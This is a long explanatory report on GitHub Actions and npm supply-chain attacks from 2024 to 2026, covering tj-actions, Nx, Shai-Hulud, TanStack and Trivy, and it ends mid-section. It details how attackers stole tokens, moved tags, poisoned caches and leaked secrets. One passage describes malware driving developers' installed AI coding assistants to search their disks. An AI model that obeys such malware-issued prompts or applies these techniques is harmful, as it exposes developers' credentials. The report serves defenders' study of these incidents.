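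Gil, Hahami and colleagues at the security company Palo Alto Networks reconstructed the sequence below in *GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack*. They confirmed their findings with the maintainers of SpotBugs and reviewdog, according to SecurityWeek's *Compromised SpotBugs Token Led to GitHub Actions Supply Chain Hack* (2025). Times are in UTC.

| When | What the attackers did | Permission they relied on | What they gained |
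|---|---|---|---|
| 6 December 2024 | Sent a change to a SpotBugs repository | A workflow that ran outsiders' code with secrets | A SpotBugs maintainer's PAT |
| 11 March 2025, 10:50 | Invited their own account to SpotBugs' main repository | The PAT could add members | Write access |
| 11 March, 10:52 | Planted a workflow there | Write access | A reviewdog maintainer's PAT |
| 11 March, 18:42 | Moved a tag of reviewdog/action-setup | The PAT could push tags | The tj-actions bot's PAT |
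| 14 March, 16:57 | Moved every tag of tj-actions/changed-files | The bot's PAT could write to the repository | Code running in the jobs of the action's users |

The attackers did not need to break into GitHub for any of this. GitHub told SecurityWeek that it had no evidence of a break-in (*Impact, Root Cause of GitHub Actions Supply Chain Hack Revealed*).

### Why an outsider's pull request could read a secret

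A pull request is a proposal to merge a change into a repository, and public projects generally accept them from strangers. GitHub normally withholds secrets from workflows triggered by a pull request from a fork, but a project can instead use the pull_request_target trigger, which runs the workflow in the context of the repository receiving the request. According to the security company Endor Labs, such a workflow has that repository's secrets, tokens and write permissions.

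A project might have good reason to use this, for example to label each new proposal, which requires write permission. The outsider cannot rewrite the job's instructions because GitHub takes the workflow file from the project's own code. But if the workflow fetches and runs the proposed code, the outsider's code runs with the project's secrets, possibly before any maintainer has looked at it.

SpotBugs had a workflow like this in a repository called sonar-findbugs. On 28 November 2024, a maintainer who was having trouble with the builds changed the workflow to use their own PAT. Eight days later, the attackers sent a pull request that altered a script the workflow ran during the build, and the altered script gave them the PAT.

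If the workflow had used only the temporary token that GitHub issues to each job, the attackers could have accessed only one repository, and only until the job ended. The maintainer's PAT also worked in SpotBugs' main repository, and it still worked when the attackers used it 95 days later. Gil and colleagues do not know why the attackers waited. The attackers may have been watching for a valuable target to adopt changed-files, since their first target, a project at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, began using it only on 7 March.

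### From SpotBugs to reviewdog

On 11 March the attackers used the PAT to invite a throwaway account to SpotBugs' main repository. Membership gave the account write access, and two minutes later it pushed a branch containing a malicious workflow. It deleted the branch within a second, but GitHub had already started the workflow. The workflow encrypted all the repository's secrets so that only the attackers could read them, then saved them in a file for the attackers to download.

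One of those secrets was the PAT of a reviewdog maintainer who also worked on SpotBugs. Gil and colleagues estimate that the token had access to both SpotBugs and reviewdog/action-setup, the action that installs reviewdog. A fine-grained token restricted to SpotBugs' repositories would not have given the attacker access to reviewdog/action-setup.

Reviewdog automatically invited contributors to join its organisation and gave them write access. In March, its maintainers at first thought the attackers had either abused these invitations or taken over a contributor's account. The discovery of the stolen PAT in April showed that the attackers had used that token instead. But automatically giving contributors write access still adds to the risk, because it increases the number of people whose tokens can alter the project.

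### How a commit in a fork became reviewdog's code

The attackers wanted reviewdog/action-setup's v1 tag to point to hostile code. They put that code in a fork of the repository. A maintainer might have come across it if they had pushed it to a branch of the repository itself.

GitHub treats a repository and its forks as one network, so anyone who knows the SHA of a commit in a fork can open it at the original repository's address. GitHub displays a warning that the commit belongs to no branch of that repository. An outsider with no permissions can therefore make code available under a well-known project's name. This is normally harmless because none of the project's tags or branches point to that code, but the stolen PAT let the attackers point the v1 tag at their commit.

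To prepare, the attackers used a second throwaway account to fork action-setup at 17:06 on 11 March. They then added 13 commits, some that inserted hostile code and some that removed it. At 18:42 they moved the tag to a hostile commit, where it stayed until 20:31.

By the time Gil and colleagues investigated, the account and its fork had disappeared from GitHub, but they could still find the commits through reviewdog's repository. They suspect that the attackers changed the account's email address to a disposable one that breaks GitHub's rules so that GitHub would hide the account and all its activity. Only GitHub could confirm this.

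A commit made in a fork can also appear under the original project's name, so a customer who finds a SHA there can't conclude that anyone at the project accepted the commit.

### How reviewdog's code ran inside tj-actions

A workflow in the tj-actions/changed-files repository called tj-actions/eslint-changed-files, which called reviewdog/action-setup. The workflow therefore ran the hostile code in a job that held the bot's PAT. CIRCL's *CVE-2025-30154 (GCVE-0-2025-30154)* (2025), a copy of the official vulnerability record, reports that the code wrote secrets to the workflow's log. The repository is public, so the attackers presumably read the PAT there.

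The same record lists five other reviewdog actions that called action-setup by its v1 tag and describes them as compromised "regardless of version or pinning method". Pinning one of the five did not pin the code it called, as was also the case with Codecov's GitHub action in 2021.

Gil and colleagues also estimated how many public repositories the altered tag could have reached. They counted about 3,000 that depended on action-setup directly, and almost 160,000 at the third level of dependence below that. Many of these repositories were in no immediate danger. Projects that used changed-files, for instance, did not run reviewdog's code on 11 March, because that code ran only in changed-files' own workflow. They became exposed when the attackers used the bot's PAT to alter changed-files itself.

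### What happens when someone moves every old tag

The bot's personal access token had write access to the changed-files repository. The security company Snyk points out that the attack could not have happened without that access. The attackers practised on 12 and 13 March by creating and deleting tags in a fork of the project. On 14 March they used malicious code written specifically for Coinbase's project, and less than two hours after it ran there, they moved all the changed-files tags. In *tj-action/changed-files GitHub action was compromised*, a message to a security mailing list, Esler (2025) put the time of the move at 16:57:45 and counted 361 tagged versions, all pointing to one malicious commit.

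The attacker moved the old tags to hostile code, which also reached cautious users who had put off installing new releases. GitHub looks up a tag each time a workflow runs, so someone who had stayed on v35 for months ran the same code as someone on the latest version. Nothing changed in the user's own repository, so there was no new version number or altered line to review.

The researcher Adnan Khan had warned about this 14 months earlier, using the same action as his example. In *CVE-2023-49291 and More* (adnanthekhan, 2024), he showed in his own fork that an attacker with write access could move a changed-files tag and copy the original commit's author and date, leaving little visible sign of the change. He had found that the project's tests ran under pull_request_target with a token that could write to the repository. The maintainer fixed this within two days of his report in November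 2023, but Khan cautioned that anyone who stole a maintainer's PAT could do the same damage. He also noted that Hugging Face's transformers, a popular library of AI models, was then using the action in a workflow whose token could write to the library's repository.

The 2025 attackers made their commit look like it came from Renovate, a bot that routinely updates dependencies. Git accepts any author name, and this commit had no verified signature. Investigators disagree about how it entered the project. Sharma (2025), in *Harden-Runner detection*, wrote that the attackers created it outside the repository, as they had at reviewdog. Gil and colleagues wrote that the attackers added it to a genuine Renovate pull request, which the project merged automatically. The effect on users was the same either way, because the moved tags pointed to the commit.

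### Why public projects lost their secrets and private ones mostly did not

The runner holds a job's secrets in memory while the job runs. The hostile code searched the memory of the runner's main process for values marked as secret and printed them in the job's log. It could therefore collect more than the altered Codecov script, which read only environment variables. The hostile code worked only on Linux runners, according to GitGuardian, a company that searches for leaked credentials.

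GitHub's masking did not hide the output because the code encoded everything twice in Base64, a standard way of writing data as ordinary characters. Legit Security thinks this was meant to avoid automated detection. Base64 uses no key, so anyone who found the output could decode it.

OX Security notes that anyone can read the workflow logs of a public repository. The attackers, or anyone else who had read about the attack, could therefore collect a project's secrets by opening its log. The code printed the same kind of output in private repositories, but only people with access to those repositories' logs could see it. Sharma found no evidence that the code sent secrets to an outside server. The Codecov script did send them to one, so it had put private projects at as much risk as public ones.

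Private projects still faced some risk. Legit Security warned that contractors and outside collaborators who shouldn't see a project's secrets can often read its build logs. A company might also use the same credential in public and private repositories. Stiliadis (2025), in *GitHub Action tj-actions/changed-files supply chain attack*, gives the example of a key to the registry where a company keeps its packages or containers. A public project's log would then have revealed the key to the company's private software.

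### From 23,000 repositories to 218

Sharma reported that more than 23,000 repositories used changed-files, and many early accounts treated this as the number affected. That figure was later replaced by 218, the number of repositories known to have leaked secrets, or about 0.9% of 23,000.

Daily Security Review's *GitHub Supply Chain Attack Exposes Secrets in 218 Repositories* reports that Endor Labs looked at the 22 hours from 16:00 on 14 March and found 5,416 repositories that referred to the action. Of these, 614 ran it during that time, and 218 of the 614 printed secrets in their logs. Several publications repeated the figure of 218 without saying where it came from. Infosecurity Magazine's *Tj-actions Supply Chain Attack Traced Back to Single GitHub Token Compromise* credited only "a more thorough investigation". SecurityWeek and Raywood, in *Breached GitHub Data May Only be Short-Lived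 Access Tokens*, both trace it to Endor Labs, so the repeated reports amount to a single count.

Most of the gap therefore exists because most of the repositories did not run the action that day. The attack began on a Friday afternoon UTC and ended on Saturday, when many developers were not working. Among the 614 that did run it, some had pinned the action to a commit SHA, and others ran it before the attackers had moved all the tags. The drop from 23,000 to 5,416 is harder to explain. It probably comes from different search methods, since GitGuardian found 14,000 repositories by looking for changes to workflow files over the previous six months.

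GitGuardian's separate analysis supports the general scale. It found 1,104 workflow runs during the attack, of which 276 showed signs of the malicious code, including 15 that had no secrets to leak. Of the 603 secrets it counted as leaked, 466 were temporary job tokens, and the other 137 included AWS keys, Docker Hub passwords and personal access tokens. Henrik Plate of Endor Labs told Raywood that a temporary token can only be used while its job is running, and that the attackers could have paused the jobs to gain time, though he had seen no sign that they did.

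The number of repositories that leaked secrets could be higher than 218. By the time GitGuardian looked, the owners of 237 repositories had deleted the relevant logs, as security companies had advised. If all 237 had leaked secrets and Endor Labs had missed every one, the total would be 455, still only about 2% of 23,000. Neither company could inspect the logs of private repositories, where fewer people could see the leaked secrets.

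Because the logs were public, the leaked secrets were much easier to count than those in the Codecov breach. But the logs do not record who read them, so they cannot show how many of the 603 secrets anyone later used. Stiliadis, writing the day after the attack, had no evidence that it had led to tampering with other open-source packages.

### What gave the attack away

Sharma's company, StepSecurity, makes Harden-Runner, a tool that records which internet addresses a job contacts and raises an alarm when an unfamiliar one appears. On 14 March it detected changed-files contacting an unfamiliar address, from which the hostile code was downloading the script that searched the runner's memory. If the attackers had included that script in the action itself, Harden-Runner would have had no unusual traffic to detect, because the code wrote the stolen secrets to GitHub's own logs.

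StepSecurity confirmed the compromise at about 17:00, within minutes of when Esler says the attackers moved the tags, though StepSecurity's timeline appears to round to the hour. Khan had expected such an attack to go unnoticed for days. But early detection by one company did not stop other companies' jobs from running the action. GitHub removed the action at about 14:00 on 15 March, some 21 hours after the attackers had moved the tags, and restored a clean version eight hours later. Workflows that depended on the action could fail during those eight hours.

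CISA told organisations to check whether they had used the action between 12 March and 12:00 on 15 March. The start date was cautious, since the attackers did not move all the tags until 14 March, but the period ended two hours too early according to StepSecurity's timeline. A company that checked only that period could have missed a leak in those two hours.

The tampering at reviewdog went unnoticed until Khan connected it to tj-actions on 16 March, five days after it happened. GitHub's audit log, which records administrative and security events, could not have revealed it. Gil and colleagues found that the log omits tag changes for organisations on GitHub's free tier. The attackers had placed their code in a fork and used the stolen PAT only to move a tag, so their changes appeared in neither the project's branches nor its audit log. Wiz's *New GitHub Action supply chain attack* (2025)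 described the two compromises as part of a chain of attacks on one valuable target, before anyone had publicly identified that target as Coinbase.

The theft that started the chain took longest to discover. GitHub Support contacted the SpotBugs maintainer on 21 March, 105 days after the malicious pull request, and provided an audit log showing how the attackers had used the stolen personal access token on 11 March. The maintainer then replaced all their tokens.

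## How did secret theft come to spread by itself through npm?

The tj-actions attackers spent more than three months moving by hand from one stolen token to the next. Malware on npm automated that work later in 2025. In August, attackers poisoned the build tool Nx so that it stole credentials from the computers that installed it. In September, a worm (a program that copies itself from one victim to the next) called Shai-Hulud used stolen publishing tokens to infect more packages. A larger wave followed in November. In May 2026, a related campaign reached TanStack, whose release job stored no publishing token.

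### A pull request title that ran as a command

Nx had a workflow that checked whether pull request titles followed its naming rules. To log each title, the workflow pasted it directly into a shell command. A shell executes certain text inside a command, so an outsider could write a title that ran code.

*MAL-2025-41436* (2025), an entry in the open-source vulnerability database OSV, reproduces Nx's advisory. Nx merged the vulnerable workflow on 21 August 2025, and somebody pointed out the flaw on X about six hours later. The team removed the workflow from the main branch the next day. But the workflow used the pull_request_target trigger, and GitHub took the workflow file from the branch a pull request targeted. Outdated branches still contained the file, and on 24 August the attackers apparently opened a pull request against one of them.

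The team had not seen how the flaw could expose secrets, because the title check had no access to them. But the check did have a GITHUB_TOKEN, and Strumpflohner explains in *S1ngularity*, Nx's post-mortem, that an old default setting in the repository gave this token write access. GitHub had switched the default to read-only in February 2023, but only for new repositories. The attackers used the token to start Nx's release workflow with an altered script, which they could do without changing the main branch that Nx had protected against direct changes. The workflow held the npm publishing token, and the script sent it to the attackers.

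### What the poisoned Nx packages took

The attackers published the first malicious versions of Nx, which people install about six million times a week, at 18:32 Eastern time on 26 August. An install script in the packages searched each machine for GitHub and npm tokens, SSH keys, environment variables and cryptocurrency wallets.

The script also tried to use AI coding assistants already installed on the victim's machine, such as Claude and Gemini. It prompted them to search the disk and list the paths of text and configuration files. StepSecurity called this the first known case of malware using developers' AI command-line tools. It probably added little to the theft, since the assistants were told only to list files, which ordinary code can do. But if a developer has given an assistant broad permission to read the disk, malware running under the same account can use that permission.

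The script then used the victim's login to GitHub's command-line tool to create a public repository in the victim's account, where it uploaded what it had found. The attackers needed no server of their own, and the uploads went to a site developers use all day. As in the tj-actions attack, the script only encoded the data twice in Base64, so anyone who found a repository could decode it. TAG Security's *The Nx s1ngularity Attack Leading to Credentials Leak* counts more than 1,400 of these repositories. GitHub began to hide them more than ten hours after the first malicious version appeared.

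Some victims had no project that used Nx. They only had to open VS Code with the Nx Console extension, which installed the newest version of Nx just to check its version number. In May 2026, attackers poisoned the extension itself and used it to reach GitHub's internal repositories.

From 28 August, attackers logged in with stolen GitHub tokens and made some of the victims' private repositories public, according to Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem*. This also exposed any secrets inside those repositories.

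### How Shai-Hulud closed the loop

The Nx malware collected npm tokens for the attackers to use, whereas Shai-Hulud used the tokens itself. Its install script looked for an npm token on the victim's machine and, if it found one, published infected versions of the packages that the token gave access to. Users who installed those versions ran the same script, and some of them had publishing tokens of their own, so the malware could keep spreading without further action by the attackers.

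*Shai-Hulud* (2025), a GitGuardian analysis syndicated by Security Boulevard, describes an attack discovered on 15 September that hit @ctrl/tinycolor, a package for handling colours, and 150 other packages. The malware also planted workflows in the projects it could write to and copied private repositories into public ones. Wiz linked the outbreak to the Nx theft because the first packages infected included those of several known Nx victims. If Wiz is right, some of the credentials leaked in August had still not been replaced nearly three weeks later.

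Such a worm can spread quickly. Suppose, for example, that it steals the token of a maintainer who publishes five packages. Forty machines install each infected package before npm removes it, and 1% of those 200 machines hold a working token belonging to a different maintainer. The worm then has the tokens of two more maintainers (5 × 40 × 0.01 = 2). If the same happens with each of those tokens, the number of newly compromised maintainers doubles every round.

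| Round | New maintainers | Maintainers so far | Infected packages so far | Infected machines so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 5 | 200 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 15 | 600 |
| 2 | 4 | 7 | 35 | 1,400 |
| 3 | 8 | 15 | 75 | 3,000 |
| 4 | 16 | 31 | 155 | 6,200 |
| 5 | 32 | 63 | 315 | 12,600 |

The worm steals secrets from all 12,600 machines, although only 1% of them help it spread. If npm removed each package in half the time, only 20 machines would install it. Each infected maintainer would then lead to one more on average, and after five rounds the worm would have infected 600 machines instead of 12,600. With ten installations per package, it would soon die out. Anything else that lowers the product also slows the worm, such as having fewer machines with publishing tokens or fewer that run install scripts.

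### What changed in November

The second wave began on 24 November 2025. Wiz's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Aftermath* (2025) traces it to another unsafe use of pull_request_target, which the software company PostHog described in its post-mortem.

The new version of the worm ran before npm installed the package, whereas the Nx script had run afterwards. Unit 42 (2025), the research team of Palo Alto Networks, thought this greatly widened the worm's reach. As a fallback, the worm could also try to destroy the user's home directory. It could republish up to 100 packages for each victim, according to *Shai-Hulud Returns with Mass Credential Theft* (Hicks, 2025). At the rates in the example above, it would spread from a maintainer with 100 packages to 40 others.

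The attackers had also fixed a weakness in how they collected the secrets. In September the malware had sent CI/CD secrets to a single public address, which soon reached its request limit. GitGuardian found that the November version uploaded them to GitHub instead, as the Nx malware had done. If a victim had no GitHub credential, the worm searched GitHub for an earlier victim's stolen data and used a token from it to publish the new victim's secrets in the earlier victim's account. A company's secrets could therefore be public even if it found nothing unusual in its own accounts.

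The worm also registered infected machines as self-hosted runners and planted a workflow through which the attackers could later send them commands. GitGuardian had seen no real attempt to use this by 27 November. Another addition, a collector for secrets stored with cloud providers, could have made the losses considerably worse, but it almost never returned anything. Wiz suspects a bug made the whole step fail if any one provider's part failed.

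Researchers' counts of infected packages are close. GitGuardian had found 754 by the evening of 26 November, and *The Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm worm* (Datadog Security Labs, 2025) lists 796, which together had more than 20 million weekly downloads. GitGuardian also analysed 20,649 repositories of stolen data that were public on 24 November, while Unit 42 reported more than 25,000 and Wiz had collected over 30,000 by about 1 December. The number of repositories differs from the number of victims because a build machine that ran several jobs could publish the same secrets several times. Unit 42 found that its 25,000 repositories belonged to only about 350 users.

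The counts of secrets differ much more. In GitGuardian's set of repositories, the malware's scanner had reported about 339,000 distinct values, but many were false alarms, some of them from a component of the malware itself. GitGuardian filtered these out, added the secrets it found in the stolen environment variables, and arrived at 33,185 distinct secrets, about a ninth of which were still valid when it tested them. Wiz's figure of up to 400,000 also counts unfiltered values, so it should be compared with the 339,000. The secrets in both companies' counts had leaked, since they were in public repositories.

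Wiz estimated that 23% of the infections happened on developers' own machines, which suggests that most of the rest happened on build machines. It also found that two packages, one from Postman and one from AsyncAPI, accounted for more than 60% of infections. The worm therefore spread much less evenly than in the example above, and removing those two packages early would have prevented most of the damage.

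### How TanStack's own release job published malware

After the August attack, Nx stopped using stored npm tokens and adopted trusted publishing, npm's form of OIDC federation, which leaves no long-lived token to steal. TanStack also used trusted publishing, but on 11 May 2026 attackers got its release job to supply a publishing credential.

They began with a workflow that measured how a proposed change would affect the size of TanStack's packages. It used pull_request_target and ran the outsider's code. According to Tanner Linsley's *Postmortem* (2026) for TanStack, the workflow's author had recognised the danger and tried to give the job read-only access. But the job also used a build cache, which stores downloaded files for later jobs to reuse. GitHub's caching step writes to the cache with a separate credential that the job's permissions do not restrict. The release workflow read from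 the same cache.

The attackers' code ran at 11:11 UTC and put altered files in the cache under the name that the release workflow would look for. By 11:31 they had removed every change from their pull request and closed it, so anyone who looked at it later would have seen no changes. The altered files stayed in the cache until 19:15, when a maintainer merged an unrelated fix. The merge started the release workflow, which loaded the files.

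Hostile code was now running in a job that had permission to publish. It searched the runner's memory for the job's OIDC token, using a script copied from the tj-actions attack, and sent malicious packages directly to npm. The project's tests failed, so the workflow skipped its own publishing step, but the malicious packages were already on npm. The same thing happened in a second release run, set off by another routine merge. OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026) lists 84 malicious versions, two for each of 42 packages, published between about 19:20 and 19:26.

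Anyone who installed one of them ran code that looked for cloud keys, GitHub and npm tokens, and SSH keys. The code sent what it found through an encrypted messenger's file-upload service, so the attackers again had no server that investigators could seize. It then looked up the other packages the victim maintained and republished them with the same code inside. SLSA (2026), a project that sets security standards for software builds, reports that the worm reached more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, was hit on the same day, but the investigators it hired found no evidence that anyone had altered the code it delivers to users.

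TanStack was one target in a longer campaign called Mini Shai-Hulud. According to the security company Socket, cited in heise's *Supply chain attack on TanStack*, the campaign began on 29 April 2026, and Socket suspects a group called TeamPCP is behind it. The attackers also targeted packages on PyPI.

### What a valid attestation proves

The malicious TanStack packages had valid provenance attestations. To sign an attestation, a release job presents its OIDC token to Sigstore, a signing service, which issues a certificate in the job's name. The attackers had the real token, so Sigstore issued a valid certificate. The attestations accurately named TanStack's repository, release workflow and main branch, and a runner hosted by GitHub.

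An attestation of this kind proves which repository and workflow produced a package, but not that the workflow ran only the code its maintainers intended, or that the source code and its dependencies were safe. At TanStack, the source code was clean and the malicious files came from the cache.

This limited guarantee would still have been useful against the Nx attack. The attackers used a stolen token to publish from outside the release workflow, so their packages lacked the attestations that recent genuine versions of Nx had. Software that required attestations would have rejected the malicious versions, but npm did not require them and installed the packages anyway. Strumpflohner credits the missing attestations with revealing the attack. However, the advisory's timeline shows that users raised the alarm, so the missing attestations may have helped the team mainly by showing that the packages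 had not come from its release workflow.

npm's attestations reach only Build Level 2 of SLSA's standard, according to SLSA, although several reports claimed that the TanStack packages met Level 3. Level 2 requires a hosted build service and an authenticated record of the build. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds from one another, so that one build cannot plant files in a cache that another will use. No build may have access to the signing credentials. SLSA argues that a service that met these rules would have prevented the attack. SLSA is defending its own standard, but its argument follows from how the attack worked, since the outsider's code reached the release job only through the shared cache. Isolation would not have fixed the unsafe pull request workflow, though, and an attacker could still have used that workflow to steal any other credentials it could access.

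A customer who checked that the packages came from the expected repository and workflow would have accepted them. Two other checks could have caught the problem. The first is an alert for any failed run that produces a new release, which should not happen. Both release runs failed, so this alert would have gone off within minutes, though partly by luck, since Linsley notes that a more careful attacker would not have broken the tests. The second check is more reliable. Somebody else builds the package from the same source on separate machines and compares the results. The poisoned packages would not have matched, but this check works only if a project's builds are reproducible, meaning that the same source always produces the same files.

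### How quickly people noticed

| Attack | Entry | Method of spread | Loot | Time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nx, August 2025 | A pull request title ran as a command and exposed the npm token | Ordinary installations and an editor extension; no automatic republishing | Tokens, keys and wallet files in over 1,400 public repositories | About 2 hours to the first public report |
| Shai-Hulud, September 2025 | Infected packages, several of them from known Nx victims | Stolen npm tokens published infected versions | Developer and CI/CD secrets; private repositories made public | Identified on 15 September |
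| Shai-Hulud, November 2025 | Unsafe pull request workflow | The same, for up to 100 packages per victim | 33,185 distinct secrets in GitGuardian's sample | Same day |
| TanStack, May 2026 | Unsafe pull request workflow, poisoned cache and a token taken from memory | Trusted publishing at TanStack, then republishing of victims' packages | Cloud keys, GitHub and npm tokens, SSH keys | About 30 minutes |

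Outsiders reported the attacks on both Nx and TanStack. The first report to Nx appeared on GitHub at 20:30, and nobody on the team noticed it for 88 minutes. TanStack had no alerts for its own releases either. Linsley says detection took 20 minutes, but his timeline shows about 30, from the first malicious packages at 19:20 to the public report at about 19:50.

The worm's growth depends on when people stop installing the packages, which can be well after the attack is discovered. npm took down most of the malicious Nx versions after about four hours, but two less prominent packages stayed up for nearly twelve. TanStack could not delete most of its bad versions itself, because npm does not let maintainers withdraw a package that others depend on, so it had to wait for npm's staff. An Nx contributor installed a poisoned TanStack package about 45 minutes after the public warning, and that contributor's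 stolen token later led to the breach at GitHub.

Removing the malware from npm does not remove every copy of it. On 1 December 2025, a week after the November wave began, Wiz saw more than 200 new repositories of stolen data appear in just over 12 hours. Wiz's *Snipping the Long Tail of Shai-Hulud 2.0* found that infections continued for about a month, because companies' private registries still held infected packages and editor extensions still carried the malware.

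## How do credentials from one breach open the next?

A worm such as Shai-Hulud uses a stolen publishing token immediately. The GitHub tokens and cloud keys it collects can stay useful for much longer, and attackers have used such credentials to break into organisations unconnected to the original breach. One long chain of such breaches began in February 2026 with Trivy, a free program from Aqua Security that checks software for known vulnerabilities. Many companies run Trivy in the jobs that build and publish their software, so anyone who controls it can read the secrets in those jobs.

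### How the Trivy attackers came back

The Hacker News reported that an autonomous bot called hackerbot-claw stole a personal access token (PAT) through a Trivy workflow that used pull_request_target, the trigger that had already exposed a maintainer's token at SpotBugs. But the project's audit logs, as summarised on Stéphane Robert's blog, show that someone opened a pull request at 00:18 UTC on 27 February and closed it immediately, and that an intruder was using the PAT by 12:01 that day. The pull request from hackerbot-claw came 15 hours later. Either the bot's operator had used another account first, or two attackers had found the same flaw.

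The intruder deleted several of Trivy's releases and published two malicious versions of its VS Code extension. Aqua disclosed the incident on 1 March and rotated its credentials, which means revoking the old ones and issuing replacements. The attackers returned on 19 March with a credential that still worked.

The order in which a team replaces credentials matters because one credential can give access to others. Suppose an intruder has a token that can write to a repository. If the team adds a new cloud key to the repository's secrets before revoking that token, the intruder can add a workflow that reads the key. The intruder then still has the new key after the team revokes the token, and the team believes the key is safe. To prevent this, the team has to revoke every credential the intruder might hold before storing the first replacement. Builds and releases stop working until the replacements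 are in place, which gives teams a reason to replace credentials one at a time.

Itay Shakury, Aqua's vice president of open source, said the rotation "wasn't atomic", meaning the team did not revoke everything at once. According to the project's advisory, reproduced in the vulnerability database GCVE, the rotation took a few days, during which the attackers could have used a valid token to copy the new secrets. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) gives the simpler explanation that the team missed some credentials, which the attackers kept using. Philipp Burckhardt, a researcher at the security company Socket, told The Hacker News it was still unclear which credential the attackers had used on 19 March.

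Grafana Labs missed a credential in much the same way two months later. According to Help Net Security's *GitHub, Grafana Labs breaches traced back to TanStack supply chain compromise* (2026), the company detected the TanStack attack on the day it happened and quickly replaced many of its GitHub workflow tokens. But it wrongly judged one workflow unaffected and left that workflow's token in place. The attackers used the token to copy Grafana's code and then demanded a ransom, which the company refused to pay.

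### Rewriting the tags of a security scanner

At about 17:43 UTC on 19 March, the attackers moved every tag of trivy-action, the GitHub action that runs the scanner, except 0.35.0. Socket counted 75 of 76 tags moved, while Aqua's account gives 75 in one place and 76 of 77 in another. The attackers also moved all seven tags of setup-trivy, an action that installs the scanner, and used Aqua's bot account to release a malicious version of Trivy itself. That release put people at risk even if they ran Trivy on a laptop or another build service.

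At tj-actions, the attackers pointed all the tags at a single commit. At Trivy, they made a separate commit for each tag and copied the author, dates and message of the commit it replaced, so a tag from 2021 still seemed to lead to a commit from 2021. A careful reader could spot the forgeries because they were all built on the latest code, so each supposedly old commit followed one from March 2026. They also lacked the signature that GitHub had put on the originals.

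The altered script stole secrets before running the genuine scan, so users saw the results they expected. On GitHub's runners, it searched the runner's memory, as the tj-actions code had done. On self-hosted runners, it looked in more than 50 places where people keep cloud keys, SSH keys, database passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. It encrypted what it found so that only the attackers could read it, then sent it to a server whose name resembled Aqua's. Researchers therefore could not count the leaked secrets, although they had been able to after the tj-actions breach.

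Aqua said its team contained the attack in about three hours, but it also listed trivy-action as unsafe until 05:40 the next morning, 12 hours after the attackers moved the tags. The attackers still had access on 22 March, when they published two more malicious versions as Docker images and made internal Aqua repositories public. Aqua found no sign that they had reached its commercial products, which it builds on separate systems with separate secrets.

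### From Trivy to LiteLLM and Telnyx

A job that scans a package and then publishes it may already hold the publishing token when the scanner runs, so the poisoned Trivy could give the attackers a way into other packages.

On 24 March, five days after the Trivy tags moved, attackers compromised LiteLLM on PyPI, according to Minimus' *Trivy v0.69.4 Software Supply Chain Attack*. LiteLLM is a Python library that gives programs one interface to many companies' AI models. A similar compromise of the Python package from Telnyx, a communications company, came to light on 27 March. Hartman's *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (2026) reports that Datadog traced both compromises to Trivy, but it does not say which credential gave access to Telnyx's package. The attackers could have taken it from a job that ran Trivy or from a machine that had installed the poisoned LiteLLM. Datadog advised anyone who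 had installed a malicious version of either package to treat every credential on that machine as exposed.

The stolen credentials also led to other attacks. Phoenix Security's *TeamPCP’s Five-Day Siege* describes how a new worm, CanisterWorm, used stolen npm tokens, and how the campaign reached GitHub actions published by Checkmarx, another maker of security scanners. Hartman lists the European Commission and Mercor, which supplies contractors to AI companies, among the later victims.

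By early April, the incident-response company Mandiant knew of more than 1,000 affected cloud-software environments. Hartman also repeats an estimate that the attackers had taken data from about 500,000 machines. Neither figure is a count of stolen secrets. Google's researchers said only that hundreds of thousands of them could be in circulation.

### Planting a workflow with a stolen token

A stolen GitHub token also lets an attacker plant a workflow in every repository the token can write to. The attacker can read the project's existing workflows to find the names of secrets to request, then deletes as much of the evidence as possible.

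GitGuardian reported a campaign of this kind, GhostAction, on 5 September 2025. Wiz counts 327 users, 817 repositories and 3,325 secrets affected, and lists how the attackers first got in as unknown. Their workflow, typically named "Github Actions Security", sent the secrets to an outside server. All 3,325 secrets therefore count as leaked, but it is uncertain how many were used. Victims told GitGuardian that attackers were already using AWS keys and database credentials. PyPI's *Token Exfiltration Campaign via GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025) reported that the attackers had taken some PyPI publishing tokens but did not appear to have used them on PyPI, which cancelled the tokens.

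The Megalodon campaign of May 2026 was larger and faster. The security company SafeDep, cited in VPNCentral's *Megalodon campaign hit 5,500 GitHub repos with malicious CI/CD workflows*, counted 5,718 malicious commits in 5,561 public repositories between 11:36 and 17:48 UTC on 18 May, or about 15 a minute. The attackers used author names that resembled bots', so the commits looked like routine maintenance. According to ThaiCERT's *Megalodon Supply Chain Attack Impacts More Than 5,500 GitHub Repositories*, the campaign was discovered because Tiledesk, an open-source chat package, was distributing code from its compromised repository. SafeDep's figures don't show how many of the planted workflows ran or found anything to steal.

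A workflow similar to GhostAction's appeared on 8 October 2026. Infosecurity Magazine reported that two developers' accounts had pushed it to hundreds of repositories, and that Socket had found the file in tens of thousands. Besides collecting stored secrets, this version searched each repository's entire Git history, so it could recover a key committed by mistake and deleted years earlier. It reached repositories that had been inactive for a decade. It also reached a project owned by Uber, because one of the two developers had created it and still had write access. Socket confirmed that the workflow had run in some repositories, but had not seen any malicious packages on PyPI or on crates.io, the Rust package registry.

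Like the Nx attackers, those behind the Gheist campaign, which Wiz tracked from 15 September 2026, needed no server of their own. Help Net Security's *Private repos still leak secrets to Gheist, a stolen GitHub token campaign* (2026) describes how a program created a branch in every repository that a stolen token could open, then added a workflow that printed the secrets to the job's log. Writing the secrets in Base32, an encoding similar to Base64, got them past GitHub's masking. The program then downloaded the log and deleted the record of the run a few seconds later.

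Wiz found more than 13,500 of these branches, planted from over 850 accounts, but far fewer thefts succeeded. GitHub had begun holding suspicious workflow runs in public repositories for approval, and Infosecurity Magazine reported that every public Gheist run Wiz examined was still on hold. The workflows did run in private repositories, where the secrets at risk included production credentials. Wiz confirmed this partly from Amazon's logs, which remain even if a run is deleted from GitHub. They showed jobs on the attackers' branches logging in to the victims' AWS accounts.

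### Counting the victims of wfx-loot

On 10 November 2026, attackers began another campaign, which the security company Aikido named wfx-loot. For each repository, they first opened a pull request titled "docs: dependency audit notes" that added a harmless file. This showed whether the stolen token could write to the repository. If it could, and the repository's setup would let their code run, they sometimes followed with a script of about 1,500 lines that collected secrets.

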